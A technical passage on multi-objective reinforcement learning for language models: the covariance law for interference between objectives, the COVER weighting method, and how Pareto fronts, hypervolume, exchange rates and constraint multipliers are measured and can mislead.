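The first term is the average score under q. The second contains the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if q equals p and grows as q moves away from p. A larger step size η permits a larger move. The best choice is

p⁺(y) = p(y) exp(ηs(y)) / Z, where Z = Σ p(y) exp(ηs(y)).

This is an exponentially tilted version of the current policy: each answer's probability is multiplied by a factor that is exponential in its score, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The quantity to be maximised equals [log Z − KL(q ‖ p⁺)]/η, where only the divergence depends on q. The divergence reaches its minimum of zero when q = p⁺, so p⁺ is the best choice.

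For a small η, exp(ηs) is approximately 1 + ηs. If s̄ is the current average score, then Z is approximately 1 + ηs̄, and so

p⁺(y) ≈ p(y) [1 + η(s(y) − s̄)].

Let r(y) be the answer's reward on one objective. Multiplying both sides by r(y) and adding over all answers gives the change in that objective's average:

E_p⁺[r] − E_p[r] = η Σ p(y) r(y) (s(y) − s̄) + O(η²) = η Cov(r, s) + O(η²).

Averaging over prompts gives the covariance law: to first order, an objective rises if its reward covaries positively with the combined score among answers to the same prompt, and falls if it covaries negatively.

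In the group of four answers, multiplying each answer's correctness advantage by the sum of its two advantages gives 6, 0, −1 and 8, which average 3.25. The average for brevity is also 3.25, so the law predicts that both objectives will improve. The two advantages have conflicting signs in half the answers, but they agree more strongly in W and Z than they conflict in X and Y. The advantage-sign rate doesn't capture this because it ignores the size of the advantages.

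If the combined score is a weighted sum with weights λⱼ, the covariance for objective m separates into

Cov(rₘ, s) = λₘ Var(rₘ) + Σ λⱼ Cov(rₘ, rⱼ),

where the sum covers the other objectives. The first term can never be negative, so an objective declines only if its disagreements with the others outweigh its own variance. Suppose correctness has a variance of 0.04 and a covariance of −0.06 with brevity. Equal weights of 0.5 give 0.02 − 0.03 = −0.01, and correctness falls. A weight of 0.75 on correctness gives 0.03 − 0.015 = 0.015, and it rises. If all the answers to a prompt are wrong, correctness has no variance there, and to first order the prompt has no effect on it in either direction.

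The law assumes that training can change the probability of each answer independently. In a network it can't, because one parameter affects many answers. The dot product of an objective's gradient with the actual parameter change accounts for this, but the covariance takes much less compute because it needs only the scores.

Methods such as GRPO also clip their updates, which limits how far one update can change the probability of a token. Lu and Jiang prove that if clipping removes a small enough part of the update, an objective predicted to improve still won't decline, to first order.

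### Two answers, then three

Suppose a model gives one of two answers to a prompt. The good answer scores 1 for correctness and the bad one 0.2. The combined score depends mostly on brevity, so it is 0.6 for the good answer and 0.9 for the bad one. The model gives the bad answer with probability 0.3. With two answers, the covariance is the product of their probabilities and the two differences in score:

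0.3 × 0.7 × (1 − 0.2) × (0.6 − 0.9) = −0.050.

The exact step with η = 1 changes the probability of the bad answer to

0.3e^0.9 / (0.3e^0.9 + 0.7e^0.6) = 0.366.

Average correctness falls from 0.760 to 0.707, a loss of 0.053, which is close to the first-order prediction of 0.050. The average combined score rises from 0.690 to 0.710, so a developer who tracked only that score would see an improvement.

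Each further step raises the log-odds of the bad answer by 0.3. After ten steps its probability is 0.90, and average correctness has fallen to 0.28. The covariance is then only −0.022, because the model now rarely gives the good answer. A covariance near zero can mean that most of the drop in correctness has already happened.

With a third answer, an objective can improve and then decline. Suppose the model starts with these probabilities:

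| Answer | Probability | Correctness | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long and wrong | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Fairly short and correct | 0.45 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Very short and wrong | 0.05 | 0 | 1 |

The covariance between correctness and the score starts at +0.18, and average correctness rises from 0.45 to 0.77 after four steps of size 1. By then the long answer has almost disappeared. Of the other two, the very short answer has the higher score, so correctness falls to 0.55 after ten steps and 0.14 after twenty. The covariance turns negative during training, so a developer would need to keep measuring it.

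### Nine ways of combining objectives

Lu and Jiang define cross-objective interference as joint training improving some objectives while another deteriorates. In their experiments, an objective suffers interference if it falls from its peak while at least one other objective improves. The fall must exceed both the objective's usual fluctuation between evaluations and 15% of the range it has covered. For example, if accuracy starts at 0.02, peaks at 0.50 and ends at 0.36, it has fallen by 0.14, or 29% of its range of 0.48. This counts as interference if the fall also exceeds the usual fluctuation and another objective improved after the peak, even though the model is far more accurate than it was at the start.

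They chose the 15% threshold because it separated their runs trained on accuracy alone, which had lost at most 11% of their range, from their joint runs, which had lost between 23% and 45%. The threshold is reasonable, but those runs are not independent evidence for it. It can also count very small declines as interference, as it did for one run whose accuracy fell by only 0.04.

They compared nine scalarisation algorithms. Five combine the rewards:

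- Linear, with fixed equal weights
- Dynamic, which adjusts the weights during training
- a Lagrangian method, which treats some objectives as constraints
- smooth Tchebycheff
- PAMA, which looks for a minimum-norm combination at the level of rewards

The other four combine gradients: MGDA, GradNorm, Nash-MTL and FAMO.

The main test used MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. The accuracy reward checked the final answer. The clarity reward required a boxed answer and a visible step-by-step structure. The conciseness reward went to answers shorter than the average of all answers sampled so far, so it became harder to earn as the answers got shorter.

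They made ten runs on each of three models, including runs with COVER, their own method. Nineteen of the 30 runs met the criterion, and accuracy was always the objective that declined. Interference appeared in all ten runs on the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-1.5B, eight on its base version, and only one on Qwen3-1.7B. The choice of model evidently mattered more than the choice of algorithm. About two-thirds of the runs with clipped GRPO updates met the criterion, again mostly on the Qwen2.5 models.

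On the base model, accuracy fell the most with MGDA, by 0.42 from its peak, despite the method's first-order guarantee for every objective. The Lagrangian and Tchebycheff methods ended with the highest accuracy, 0.44, but their answers were three to four times as long as COVER's.

Other tasks showed similar losses under equal weights. On MBPP, a set of short programming problems, the share of programs that passed their tests fell from 0.565 to 0.424 as the programs shrank from 73 tokens to 19. On XSum, a news summarisation task, the summaries shrank from 44 tokens to about 4. Coverage of the reference summary fell from 0.241 to 0.054, while faithfulness rose. Both measures count word overlap with the reference, so a four-token summary can score well on faithfulness.

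### Conflict or unstable training?

Reinforcement learning can become unstable even with a single reward, so a fall in accuracy may not be caused by another objective. To tell the two causes apart, Lu and Jiang also trained the base version of Qwen2.5-1.5B on each objective alone, with three random seeds.

| Reward used in training | Final accuracy | Fall from peak accuracy | Final clarity | Answer length in tokens |
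|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | 0.535 | 0.059 | 0.893 | 505 |
| Clarity only | 0.134 | 0.349 | 0.948 | 1,020 |
| Conciseness only | 0.000 | 0.153 | 0.000 | 2 |
| All three, equal weights | 0.359 | 0.141 | 0.992 | 113 |

Joint training lowered final accuracy by 0.176 compared with training on accuracy alone. Slightly more than half of this difference came from a lower peak (0.50 against 0.59), and the rest from a larger fall afterwards. The model trained on accuracy alone also fell by 0.059 after its peak. Some of that fall may be due to chance, because the peak is the highest of many noisy evaluations on a test set of only about 100 problems. The same noise affects the joint runs, so comparing the two kinds of training is more informative than looking at either fall alone.

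The table also suggests that the conciseness reward is a more likely cause than the clarity reward. Training on accuracy alone raised clarity from 0.030 to 0.893, so a model can improve on both together. Joint training, however, produced much shorter answers than training on accuracy alone. Training on accuracy and clarity without conciseness would test this more directly.

This control shows that adding the other two rewards lowered accuracy, at least for this model and these weights, but not that the loss was unavoidable.

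The developers would not have foreseen the loss of accuracy by measuring gradient conflict. In an appendix, Lu and Jiang report the cosine between each pair of objective gradients during joint training on three models. The cosines were mostly non-negative and approached zero as training went on. If none of the cosines is negative, a small enough step along any positively weighted sum of the gradients can't make an objective worse. Noise may partly explain why the cosines were close to zero, but they don't show the persistent opposition between gradients that one might expect with a large loss of accuracy.

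### Does the covariance predict the decline?

Lu and Jiang compared each objective's covariance with how that objective changed on test prompts. They averaged the covariance over training and calculated how often it was negative for individual training prompts. The table shows results under equal weights. It includes GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and IFEval, which tests whether a model follows explicit instructions, such as to use a particular format.

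| Objective | Mean covariance × 100 | Share of prompts with a negative covariance | Change in the objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K accuracy | 1.44 | 0.00 | rose from 0.080 to 0.848 |
| XSum faithfulness | 0.30 | 0.00 | rose from 0.155 to 0.794 |
| IFEval helpfulness | 0.03 | 0.42 | fell by 0.04 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF helpfulness | −0.01 | 0.29 | rose from 0.390 to 0.717 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF harmlessness | 0.00 | 0.44 | stayed at 0.999 |
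| MBPP pass rate | 0.81 | 0.00 | fell from 0.565 to 0.424 |
| XSum coverage | 0.04 | 0.02 | fell from 0.241 to 0.054 |

The main successful prediction was for helpfulness on IFEval, which ended below its starting value while instruction-following rose by 0.19. Helpfulness had the lowest mean covariance of the three IFEval objectives and by far the most prompts with a negative covariance. But its mean covariance was slightly positive, so strictly the law predicts a small rise. The decline was also small, with a standard deviation of 0.03 across runs. The test was fairly easy too, because the helpfulness reward was just a word count, capped at 150 words, and another reward favoured shorter answers.

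The covariance was also higher while an objective was improving. On GSM8K, accuracy rose from 0.08 to 0.90 in the first 35 steps, and its covariance (multiplied by 100) averaged 5.7 over those steps. After accuracy levelled off, the average covariance dropped to 0.91 on the same scale.

The failures are more serious. On MATH-500, accuracy fell from a peak of 0.50 to 0.36, although its covariance was almost never negative. The early rise in accuracy might explain a positive average covariance there, but the MBPP pass rate never rose above its starting value, and its covariance was still clearly positive on average. The negative covariance for harmlessness on 44% of PKU-SafeRLHF prompts was also a false alarm, since harmlessness didn't decline. It was already close to its maximum, so these values were probably noise around zero.

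Lu and Jiang attribute the missed declines to the law being local, since it describes a single update and not where a long run of updates will end. This can't be the whole explanation, because the pass rate couldn't have fallen over the run if every update had raised it. Either the covariance was negative at important moments that don't show up in the averages, or some updates didn't have the effect the law predicts.

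On XSum, the averages could well hide a brief negative covariance. Coverage lost nearly half its value in the first ten steps and collapsed again around step 100, and a negative covariance during those short periods would hardly affect an average over the whole run.

On MBPP, shared parameters are a likely reason for the mismatch. If short programs pass the tests for some problems, training makes those programs more probable. It may also make the model write shorter programs for other problems, where they fail. The covariance for each problem is computed only from the answers to that problem, so it doesn't include this effect. The model may also do better on the training problems while doing worse on the test problems, and Lu and Jiang report only test results. Large updates are another possible cause, because the law omits terms in η².

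### Changing the weights when the covariance is low

If a low covariance causes an objective to decline, then raising the covariance should protect it. COVER, the method that Lu and Jiang added to their comparison, is a test of this idea. After each batch it updates a running average c̄ₘ of the covariance between objective m's reward and the weight that the clipped update gives each answer. It then compares this average with a target c*ₘ and changes the objective's weight λₘ by the rule

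log λₘ ← log λₘ + a · max(0, c*ₘ − c̄ₘ),

where a sets the speed of adjustment. The weight rises whenever the covariance is below the target and otherwise stays the same. It never falls, although its share of the total can shrink if other weights rise.

On the base version of Qwen2.5-1.5B, Lu and Jiang varied the target for accuracy and trained with three seeds at each value.

| Target | Final share of weight on accuracy | Final accuracy | Fall from peak accuracy | Conciseness |
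|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (same as Linear) | 33% | 0.358 | 0.149 | 0.959 |
| 0.15 | 38% | 0.351 | 0.165 | 0.979 |
| 0.20 | 46% | 0.389 | 0.128 | 0.946 |
| 0.30 | 61% | 0.383 | 0.117 | 0.863 |
| 0.40 | 74% | 0.435 | 0.101 | 0.859 |

The highest target raised final accuracy by 0.077 and reduced the fall in accuracy by about a third, with some loss of conciseness. But this is weak evidence that the covariance identified the right moments to intervene. The covariance normally lay between 0.05 and 0.16, so it never reached targets of 0.20 or more, and at those targets the method raised the weight on accuracy at every step. A fixed schedule that steadily raised this weight might have worked as well. The covariance could substantially affect the timing only at targets within its normal range, and at 0.15 accuracy fell at least as much as under Linear.

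An experiment on IFEval provides some evidence that timing matters. Lu and Jiang averaged the weights that COVER had used and trained other models with those averages fixed. Instruction-following reached 0.714 with COVER and 0.676 with the fixed weights, but helpfulness was higher with the fixed weights, at 0.764 against 0.729. COVER also had only a small advantage in instruction-following over equal weights, the simplest method, which scored 0.693.

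On MBPP, COVER reduced the fall in the pass rate from 0.141 to 0.090, but conciseness dropped from 0.864 to 0.720. On XSum it made no difference, and coverage ended at 0.053. The weight on coverage rose at every step, but its share had reached only 35% by step 10, when much of the loss had already occurred. On GSM8K, COVER raised the weight on accuracy on 77% of steps although accuracy was not declining, because the covariance also falls when an objective levels off. This did little harm, and accuracy ended at 0.830, compared with 0.848 under Linear.

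The best target also depended on the model. On Qwen2.5-7B, a target of 0.10 raised final accuracy from 0.299 to 0.449, but a target of 0.20 lowered it to 0.276, with large differences between seeds. A developer would have to find the target by trial and error, much as with ordinary weights. Lu and Jiang acknowledge that COVER protects a declining objective but reduces conciseness, so its model does not Pareto-dominate the one trained with equal weights.

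## What does the Pareto front of trained policies show?

Comparing COVER with equal weights involves only two models, too few to show how accuracy and conciseness trade off between those models or whether a third could do better on both. To find out, developers train policies at many different weights and plot the ones that no other policy dominates. This front shows how much one objective fell for each gain in the other under one training method, and a better method may achieve the same gain with a smaller loss.

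### Estimating a front

Developers choose several sets of weights for the objectives, train a policy with each set, and measure every policy's returns on the same test prompts. They then discard any policy that another one dominates. Training a separate model for each set of weights takes a lot of compute, so some methods train one network that takes the weights as an input, and others average the parameters of models that were each trained on a single objective.

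Suppose four trained policies have returns of (1, 4), (2, 3), (3, 3) and (4, 1), with correctness first and brevity second. The policy at (3, 3) dominates the one at (2, 3), because it is just as brief and more correct. That leaves a brief policy at (1, 4), a balanced one at (3, 3) and a thorough one at (4, 1).

Evenly spaced weights don't always produce evenly spaced policies. With a weight of w on correctness and 1 − w on brevity, the brief policy scores 4 − 3w, the balanced one 3 and the thorough one 1 + 3w. The balanced policy is therefore best for every w between 1/3 and 2/3. A developer who tried only 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 could train the same policy three times and conclude that there was no trade-off.

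### Hypervolume and the ideal point

The ideal point, here (4, 4), combines the best return on each objective. If a single policy reached it, that policy would dominate all the others and the front would show no trade-off.

The hypervolume is the size of the region that the front dominates, measured from a reference point. With a reference point of (0, 0), the brief policy covers an area of 1 × 4 = 4. The balanced policy extends the region from a correctness of 1 to 3, up to a brevity of 3, which adds 2 × 3 = 6. The thorough policy adds 1, for a hypervolume of 11. The box between the reference point and the ideal point has an area of 16, so the front dominates 11/16 of it, or about 0.69.

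Kullman (2016), in *Measuring Conflict Among Objective Functions in Multi-Objective Optimization*, uses this share to measure conflict. A larger share means that the solutions achieve more on all objectives jointly, so there is less conflict. Kullman applied the measure to plans for managing a forest in Oregon under three climate scenarios, with objectives concerning northern spotted owl habitat, sediment and fire hazard. Conflict increased with the severity of climate change.

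The hypervolume is harder to interpret than the share because it depends on how competent the policies are as well as how much the objectives conflict. If every return doubles, the hypervolume rises to 44, but the share is still 44/64 = 11/16. The returns may have doubled because the policies became twice as good or because someone multiplied the rewards by two, but the shape of the trade-off is the same in both cases.

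The share avoids this problem only when all the returns on an objective change in proportion. If every return rises by 1 instead, the share rises to 20/25 = 0.80, although moving between policies involves the same gains and losses as before. Improving a specialist can also lower the share. If the thorough policy improves from (4, 1) to (8, 1), the hypervolume rises to 15, but the box grows to 32, so the share falls to 0.47. By Kullman's measure, conflict has increased, although no policy has become worse on any objective.

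Kullman also suggests that, with two objectives, a difference of 0.01 in the share is equivalent to a 10% gain on each, because 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. This is misleading because it holds only for gains that start from the reference point. If a single policy achieves 50% of the ideal return on both objectives, raising each to 51% increases the share from 0.25 to about 0.26.

Comparing two hypervolumes doesn't show whether one front lies entirely inside the other. Another training method might produce policies at (2, 4) and (4, 1), with a hypervolume of 10. This new front has no balanced policy, but its brief policy is better than the original brief policy. Kullman detects such cases with the binary hypervolume indicator, which is the area that one front dominates and the other doesn't. Here the original front alone dominates an area of 2, and the new front alone dominates an area of 1.

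### Exchange rates and dents in the front

An exchange rate is the amount of one objective lost per unit gained on the other when moving between neighbouring policies. Moving from the brief policy to the balanced one raises correctness by 2 and lowers brevity by 1, so the exchange rate is 0.5 units of brevity per unit of correctness. Moving from the balanced policy to the thorough one raises correctness by 1 and lowers brevity by 2, so the rate is 2. A developer can see from these rates that gaining correctness means losing little brevity at first and much more later, which a single figure for the whole front would not show.

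Doubling all returns doesn't change the exchange rates, but doubling only the brevity reward doubles them. Rates in natural units, such as extra words per percentage point of accuracy, are therefore easier to compare. Each exchange rate is an average over the gap between two policies, so it is less informative when the gap is wide.

The exchange rates also determine when the best policy changes. The balanced policy overtakes the brief one at w = 1/3, where correctness has half the weight of brevity, and the thorough policy overtakes the balanced one at w = 2/3, where correctness has twice the weight. At each point, the weighted gain from switching equals the weighted loss.

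This works because the front is convex, meaning that it bulges outwards. If the balanced policy were at (2, 2) instead, neither of the other policies would dominate it, but no weighted sum would select it. Its score would be 2 at every weight, which matches or beats the brief policy's 4 − 3w only if w ≥ 2/3 and the thorough policy's 1 + 3w only if w ≤ 1/3, and these conditions can't both hold. The front would then be concave, dipping below the straight line between the two outer policies. A developer who trained only on weighted sums would find the two extremes and might assume that no compromise existed.

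Other scalarisations can find such a policy. The Tchebycheff method, for example, minimises the largest shortfall from the ideal point on any objective. The brief and thorough policies each fall short by 3 on one objective, while the policy at (2, 2) falls short by 2 on both, so the method selects it.

Such a policy may no longer be on the front if policies can be chosen at random, as in the earlier coin-toss example. An equal mix of the brief and thorough policies averages (2.5, 2.5), which dominates (2, 2). Felten's *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that the same is true of concave parts of the front in general. But Röpke's *Thinking in Trade-Offs* (2026) argues that deterministic policies are still preferable where people must be able to interpret decisions.

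Giving the agent memory can also add compromises. In an example from Röpke, an agent can collect a package for a reward of (3, 0) or deliver one for (0, 3), and both actions lead back to the same state. A deterministic agent without memory has to repeat one action forever. With a discount factor of 0.5, it earns either (6, 0) or (0, 6). An agent that remembers what it has done can alternate, which earns (4, 2) if it collects first and (2, 4) if it delivers first.

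### The price of a constraint

Instead of choosing weights, developers can set a minimum return for one objective and maximise the other. This is constrained reinforcement learning. A common way to do it is to add a term to the quantity that training maximises:

correctness + λ(brevity − c),

where c is the minimum brevity and λ is the Lagrange multiplier, which is never negative. Training raises λ when brevity is below the minimum and lowers it when brevity is above. If λ settles, its final value is the local price of the constraint: how much correctness the agent would lose per unit of additional brevity.

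Suppose the minimum brevity is 2 and the agent may mix the three original policies at random. Its best option is to use the balanced and thorough policies half the time each, for an average of (3.5, 2). Training will mix two policies only if they score equally. Ignoring c, which is the same for all policies, the balanced policy scores 3 + 3λ and the thorough one 4 + λ, so λ must be 0.5. Raising the minimum brevity from 2 to 2.1 does lower correctness by 0.05, from 3.5 to 3.45.

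The exchange rate between these two policies was 2 units of brevity per unit of correctness, and the multiplier λ is its inverse. For a minimum brevity of 3.5, the agent has to mix the brief and balanced policies, and λ is 2. For a minimum of 0.5, the thorough policy is already brief enough, so λ is 0. A multiplier of zero means that this limit doesn't reduce correctness, but correctness and brevity can still conflict under a stricter limit.

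The multiplier has no such interpretation in a concave part of the front if the agent can't use random mixtures. Suppose three policies score (1, 4), (2, 2) and (4, 1) on thoroughness and brevity, and the minimum brevity is 2. The best permitted policy is (2, 2), but no value of λ selects it, because it scores at least as well as the thorough policy only if λ ≥ 2, and at least as well as the brief one only if λ ≤ 0.5. Training may then switch back and forth between the two extremes, and the value of λ at which it happens to stop doesn't measure the rate of trade-off between thoroughness and brevity.

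### How much does a user gain?

Hayes and colleagues argue that hypervolume can't measure how useful a front is to the people who will choose from it. An extreme policy that nobody wants can add a lot of hypervolume, while a valuable policy close to existing ones adds little.

They favour the expected utility metric, which is the average utility across users with different preferences when each user chooses the policy that is best for them. Suppose users weigh the two objectives linearly, with the weight w drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. With the original front, users with w below 1/3 choose the brief policy, those with w above 2/3 choose the thorough one, and the rest choose the balanced one. Their average utility is about 3.33. The ideal point would give every user 4, so the average shortfall is about 0.67.

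Without the balanced policy, average utility falls to 3.25. Adding a policy at (2, 2) increases the hypervolume from 7 to 8 but doesn't raise average utility, because none of these users would choose that policy. The result depends on the assumed distribution. If every user weighed the objectives equally, removing the balanced policy would lower average utility from 3 to 2.5.

Sparsity measures how far apart the policies on a front are. It is the sum of the squared gaps between neighbouring values in each objective's sorted returns, added across all objectives and divided by the number of policies minus one. On the original front, the gaps are 2 and 1 for both objectives, so sparsity is (5 + 5)/2 = 5. Low sparsity gives users a finer choice, but it doesn't mean that there is little conflict or that the policies are good. Two almost identical bad policies have a sparsity near zero.

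### Why correlation along a front can mislead

Some researchers measure conflict as the correlation between objectives across the solutions on a front. With exactly two objectives, such as correctness and brevity, the rank correlation is always −1, however severe the conflict, because any policy on the front that scores higher than another on correctness must score lower on brevity.

If two policies score (3.99, 4) and (4, 3.99), for example, the objectives have a rank correlation of −1, although choosing either policy over the other gives up only 0.01 on one objective. Kullman likewise argues that the usual correlation coefficients fail to capture how much two objectives can achieve together. Kullman's pairwise measure aims to capture this and to identify correctly when two objectives don't conflict.

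The Pearson correlation isn't always −1, but it mainly reflects how straight the front is. In an example from Chugh and colleagues, 30 solutions lie along a curve, and every pair of them conflicts. Kendall's rank correlation is −1, while Pearson's is −0.91 because the front is curved, not because the objectives conflict less.

The table compares three fronts that share the same brief and thorough policies but differ in the middle one.

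| | Middle policy (3, 3) | Middle policy (2.5, 2.5) | Middle policy (2, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the ideal box | 0.69 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| Expected utility | 3.33 | 3.25 | 3.25 |
| Rank correlation | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Pearson correlation | −0.93 | −1 | −0.93 |
| Turning angle | 37° | 0° | 37° |
| Sparsity | 5 | 4.5 | 5 |

The first and last fronts have the same Pearson correlation, although one has a good compromise and the other a poor one. These fronts are mirror images, and Pearson's coefficient doesn't depend on which way a front bends.

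The turning angle, the change in direction between one segment of a front and the next, comes from *LLM-Based Evaluation Planning for Heterogeneous Optimization* (2026). The paper classifies test problems by conflict using the shape of the front, because rank correlation is often not enough. It scales both objectives to the same range and treats larger angles and stronger curvature as signs of more conflict. By that standard, the straight front in the table has the least conflict, although the first front offers a better compromise. The turning angle seems to measure how much exchange rates vary rather than how high they are.

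### Three or more objectives

Correlation is more informative with three or more objectives, because one policy can score higher than another on two of them while both are on the front. Suppose the brief, balanced and thorough policies score 1, 2 and 3 for harmlessness. Correctness and harmlessness then have a rank correlation of +1, and each has a rank correlation of −1 with brevity. A developer could reasonably suspect that the trade-off is between brevity and the other two.

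In *A Technique Based on Trade-off Maps to Visualise and Analyse Relationships*, Lankaites Pinheiro, Landa-Silva and Atkin take a Kendall correlation between two objectives below −0.5 as evidence of a trade-off and one above 0.5 as a sign that the objectives could be combined. A value near zero rules out a global relationship, but the objectives may still be related locally.

Chugh and colleagues review methods that use correlations to leave out redundant objectives, which makes the search for a front easier. Most use Pearson's or Kendall's coefficient. Another measure, nonlinear correlation information entropy, sorts the solutions into a grid by their ranks on two objectives and measures how well their position on one predicts their position on the other. It can detect a relationship that reverses partway along the front, which a rank correlation might miss. But it has no sign, so researchers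 give it the sign of the covariance, and a single sign can't describe a relationship that reverses.

A more direct method in the same review, by Brockhoff and Zitzler, checks whether dropping an objective changes which solutions dominate which. This can happen even when the correlation is high. Suppose the discarded policy at (2, 3) scores 4 for harmlessness, the highest of all. It now belongs on the front, and the correlation between correctness and harmlessness falls from 1 to 0.33. If the developers had dropped harmlessness because it correlated perfectly with correctness among the other three policies, they would have discarded their safest policy.

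### Could a better method shrink the trade-off?

Experiments by Röpke show how much a measured front can depend on the training method.

Röpke's method, IPRO, repeatedly uses an ordinary single-objective learning algorithm to look for a policy that exceeds a chosen target on every objective. After each search, it rules out regions of possible returns that the result shows to be dominated or, if the search is reliable, unreachable. Röpke tested it with PPO, A2C and DQN as the learning algorithm. Among the competing methods, GPI-LS and Envelope rely on weighted sums of the objectives, while PCN trains a network to produce the returns a user requests.

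The table gives the ε distance from the best known front, averaged over five random seeds. The ε distance is the smallest amount that, added to all of a method's returns, would let its policies match or beat every policy on that front. In the worked example, a method that found only the brief and thorough policies would have an ε distance of 2.

| Method | Deep Sea Treasure | Minecart | MO-Reacher |
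|---|---|---|---|
| IPRO with PPO | 0.0 | 0.66 | 5.75 |
| IPRO with A2C | 0.2 | 0.54 | 2.84 |
| IPRO with DQN | 0.0 | 1.11 | 15.02 |
| PCN | 0.0 | 0.67 | 18.95 |
| GPI-LS | 5.2 | 0.42 | 8.50 |
| Envelope | 28.6 | 0.42 | 11.41 |

In Deep Sea Treasure, a submarine has to find treasure while using little fuel, and the front has concave parts. The two methods based on weighted sums missed policies there, as theory predicts. They did best in Minecart, where an agent collects two kinds of ore while saving fuel, and the designers intended the front to be convex. In MO-Reacher, which has four objectives, changing only the learning algorithm within IPRO reduced the distance from 15.02 to 2.84. A developer who had used only DQN might have attributed much of that difference to conflict among the objectives.

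The best known front is an estimate, because Röpke built it by pooling the final fronts from all methods and runs. A distance of zero therefore means only that no other run found anything better. The ranking of methods also depends on the measure. In Minecart, GPI-LS and Envelope had the smallest ε distance, but IPRO with PPO or A2C did better on maximum utility loss, which is the most that any user in a chosen class would lose by having to choose from the method's front.

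In *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) found similar evidence in language models trained to write summaries that were both good and concise. Their method, RACO, starts from the weighted sum of the two gradients and adds a correction towards the objective that would otherwise improve least. It limits the correction so that neither objective is favoured beyond the weight the user gave it. They trained Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.1 8B at five weights from 0.2 to 0.8 and compared RACO with two other methods. RACO produced the outermost front on both models. With unequal weights, the other methods generally improved the more heavily weighted objective at the expense of the less heavily weighted one, while RACO improved both.

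It might seem that RACO resolved much of the conflict, but the definition of the scores limits how far it could do so. The score for each objective is the average of σ(log π(y⁺) − log π(y⁻)) over pairs of existing summaries. Here σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, y⁺ is the summary that the objective favours, and y⁻ is the other one. Quality and conciseness favour different summaries in 60% of the pairs. For such a pair, the two scores always add up to 1, because σ(d) + σ(−d) = 1. If the test pairs have the same share of conflict and b is the average score on the remaining 40%, the two overall scores add up to

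0.6 + 0.8b.

Since b can't exceed 1, the total can't exceed 1.4, although the ideal point would have a total of 2. On pairs where the objectives conflict, any gain for conciseness is an equal loss for quality, so a method can raise the total only by learning more from the pairs where they agree. RACO's better front therefore shows that the other methods had failed to learn something useful for both objectives, while the conflicting pairs still conflict. A front based on newly written summaries wouldn't have this limit, because a model could write a summary that is both better and shorter than either one in the data.

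In other cases, developers can get an upper limit from optimisation. If the balanced policy at (3, 3) has the highest possible sum of returns, no policy can have a sum above 6, so (4, 4) is impossible. Repeating this for other weights would enclose the true front between the policies found and the limits. But reinforcement learning rarely guarantees that it has found the maximum, and Pareto stationarity doesn't guarantee it either. In practice, the best evidence that a trade-off is unavoidable is often that several different methods have failed to improve on it.

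### Reference points, seeds and evaluators

A different reference point can make the same front look much better or worse. The original front covers 0.69 of the ideal box when measured from (0, 0) and 0.92 when measured from (−4, −4). It covers 4/9, or 0.44, when measured from (1, 1), the lowest returns on the front, and the brief and thorough policies then add no area.

This matters because researchers often take the reference point from their own results. *Learning Pareto Stationary Fronts via Single-Pass Backpropagation* (2026) reports the share of the box for objectives where lower values are better, and sets the reference point 0.05 above the worst value any compared method produced. Adding a very poor method to the comparison would raise every other method's share.

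The reference point can also change which front has the larger hypervolume. The earlier alternative with policies at (2, 4) and (4, 1) had a hypervolume of 10, against 11 for the original front. But if users won't accept a brevity below 2.5, a reference point of (0, 2.5) is more appropriate, and the alternative then has the larger hypervolume, 3 against 2.5. It is best to set the reference point at the lowest acceptable returns before seeing any results.

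Multiplying one reward by a constant doesn't change the share if the reference and ideal points are rescaled with it. Stretching some parts of the scale more than others does change the share. In the worked example, squaring the correctness returns lowers it from 0.69 to 0.55, although the policies and their ranking on each objective stay the same. Such choices of scale are common with reward models, whose scores often have no natural unit.

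Random variation between training runs can be as large as the differences between methods. In Röpke's Deep Sea Treasure results, Envelope's average distance of 28.6 had a spread of ±46.8. Four runs with a distance of about 5 and one of about 122 would produce these figures, so the method may usually have done about as well as GPI-LS. Reporting only the best run hides this variation. Felten, for example, plots the front with the highest hypervolume among all runs. Such a plot shows what a method can achieve, but not what a developer should expect from a single run.

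Noisy evaluation can also make a trade-off appear where there is none. If a developer tests a policy with true scores of (3, 3) three times, the results might be (3.2, 2.8), (3, 3) and (2.8, 3.2). None of these dominates another, so they look like a front with an exchange rate of 1. Discarding dominated policies also favours those that were lucky in testing, which makes the front look better than it is. Testing the remaining policies again on new prompts reduces this bias. Hayes and colleagues add that errors in estimated returns can lead users to pass over the policy that would suit them best.

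For language models, the front also depends on who or what scores the answers. Chen and colleagues trained models for helpfulness and harmlessness, scored each objective with a separate judge model, and report better trade-offs for RACO on these scores. They also used GPT-5.1 to compare RACO's answers with those of the other methods, with instructions to prioritize harmlessness. At equal weights, it chose RACO's answers in 47% to 71% of comparisons, depending on the base model and the competing method. When harmlessness had a high weight in training, RACO was slightly less harmless than some competitors but much more helpful. This looks like a good trade-off on a plot of the two scores, but a judge that puts harmlessness first may still choose the competitor.

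## How does conflict show in a finished agent's choices and internals?

A Pareto front shows each policy's average returns over many decisions, so it doesn't show which decisions involved a trade-off. A model that is more harmful on average than another may be slightly worse in every answer or much worse in a few. To find out, developers have to examine the finished agent's choices and how its network computes them.

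### Comparing two actions term by term

Many reinforcement learning agents choose actions by their Q-values. The Q-value of an action is the return that the agent expects if it takes that action now and follows its usual policy afterwards. If the reward is a sum of several terms, one per objective, the Q-value is also a sum:

Q(s, a) = Σ Q_c(s, a),

where Q_c is the expected return on term c alone. Agents normally learn only the total. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019) proposed learning a separate estimate for each term, so that people can see why an agent prefers one action to another.

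Suppose a robot is carrying glasses to the kitchen. It can cut through a crowded room or go around through the hall. Its estimates are as follows.

| | Speed | Battery | Breakage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go round | 4 | 3 | −1 | 6 |
| Cut through | 6 | 4 | −6 | 4 |
| Difference | −2 | −1 | +5 | +2 |

The robot goes round because breakage favours that route by 5, more than the other two terms combined favour cutting through. The totals of 6 and 4 don't show that the terms disagree.

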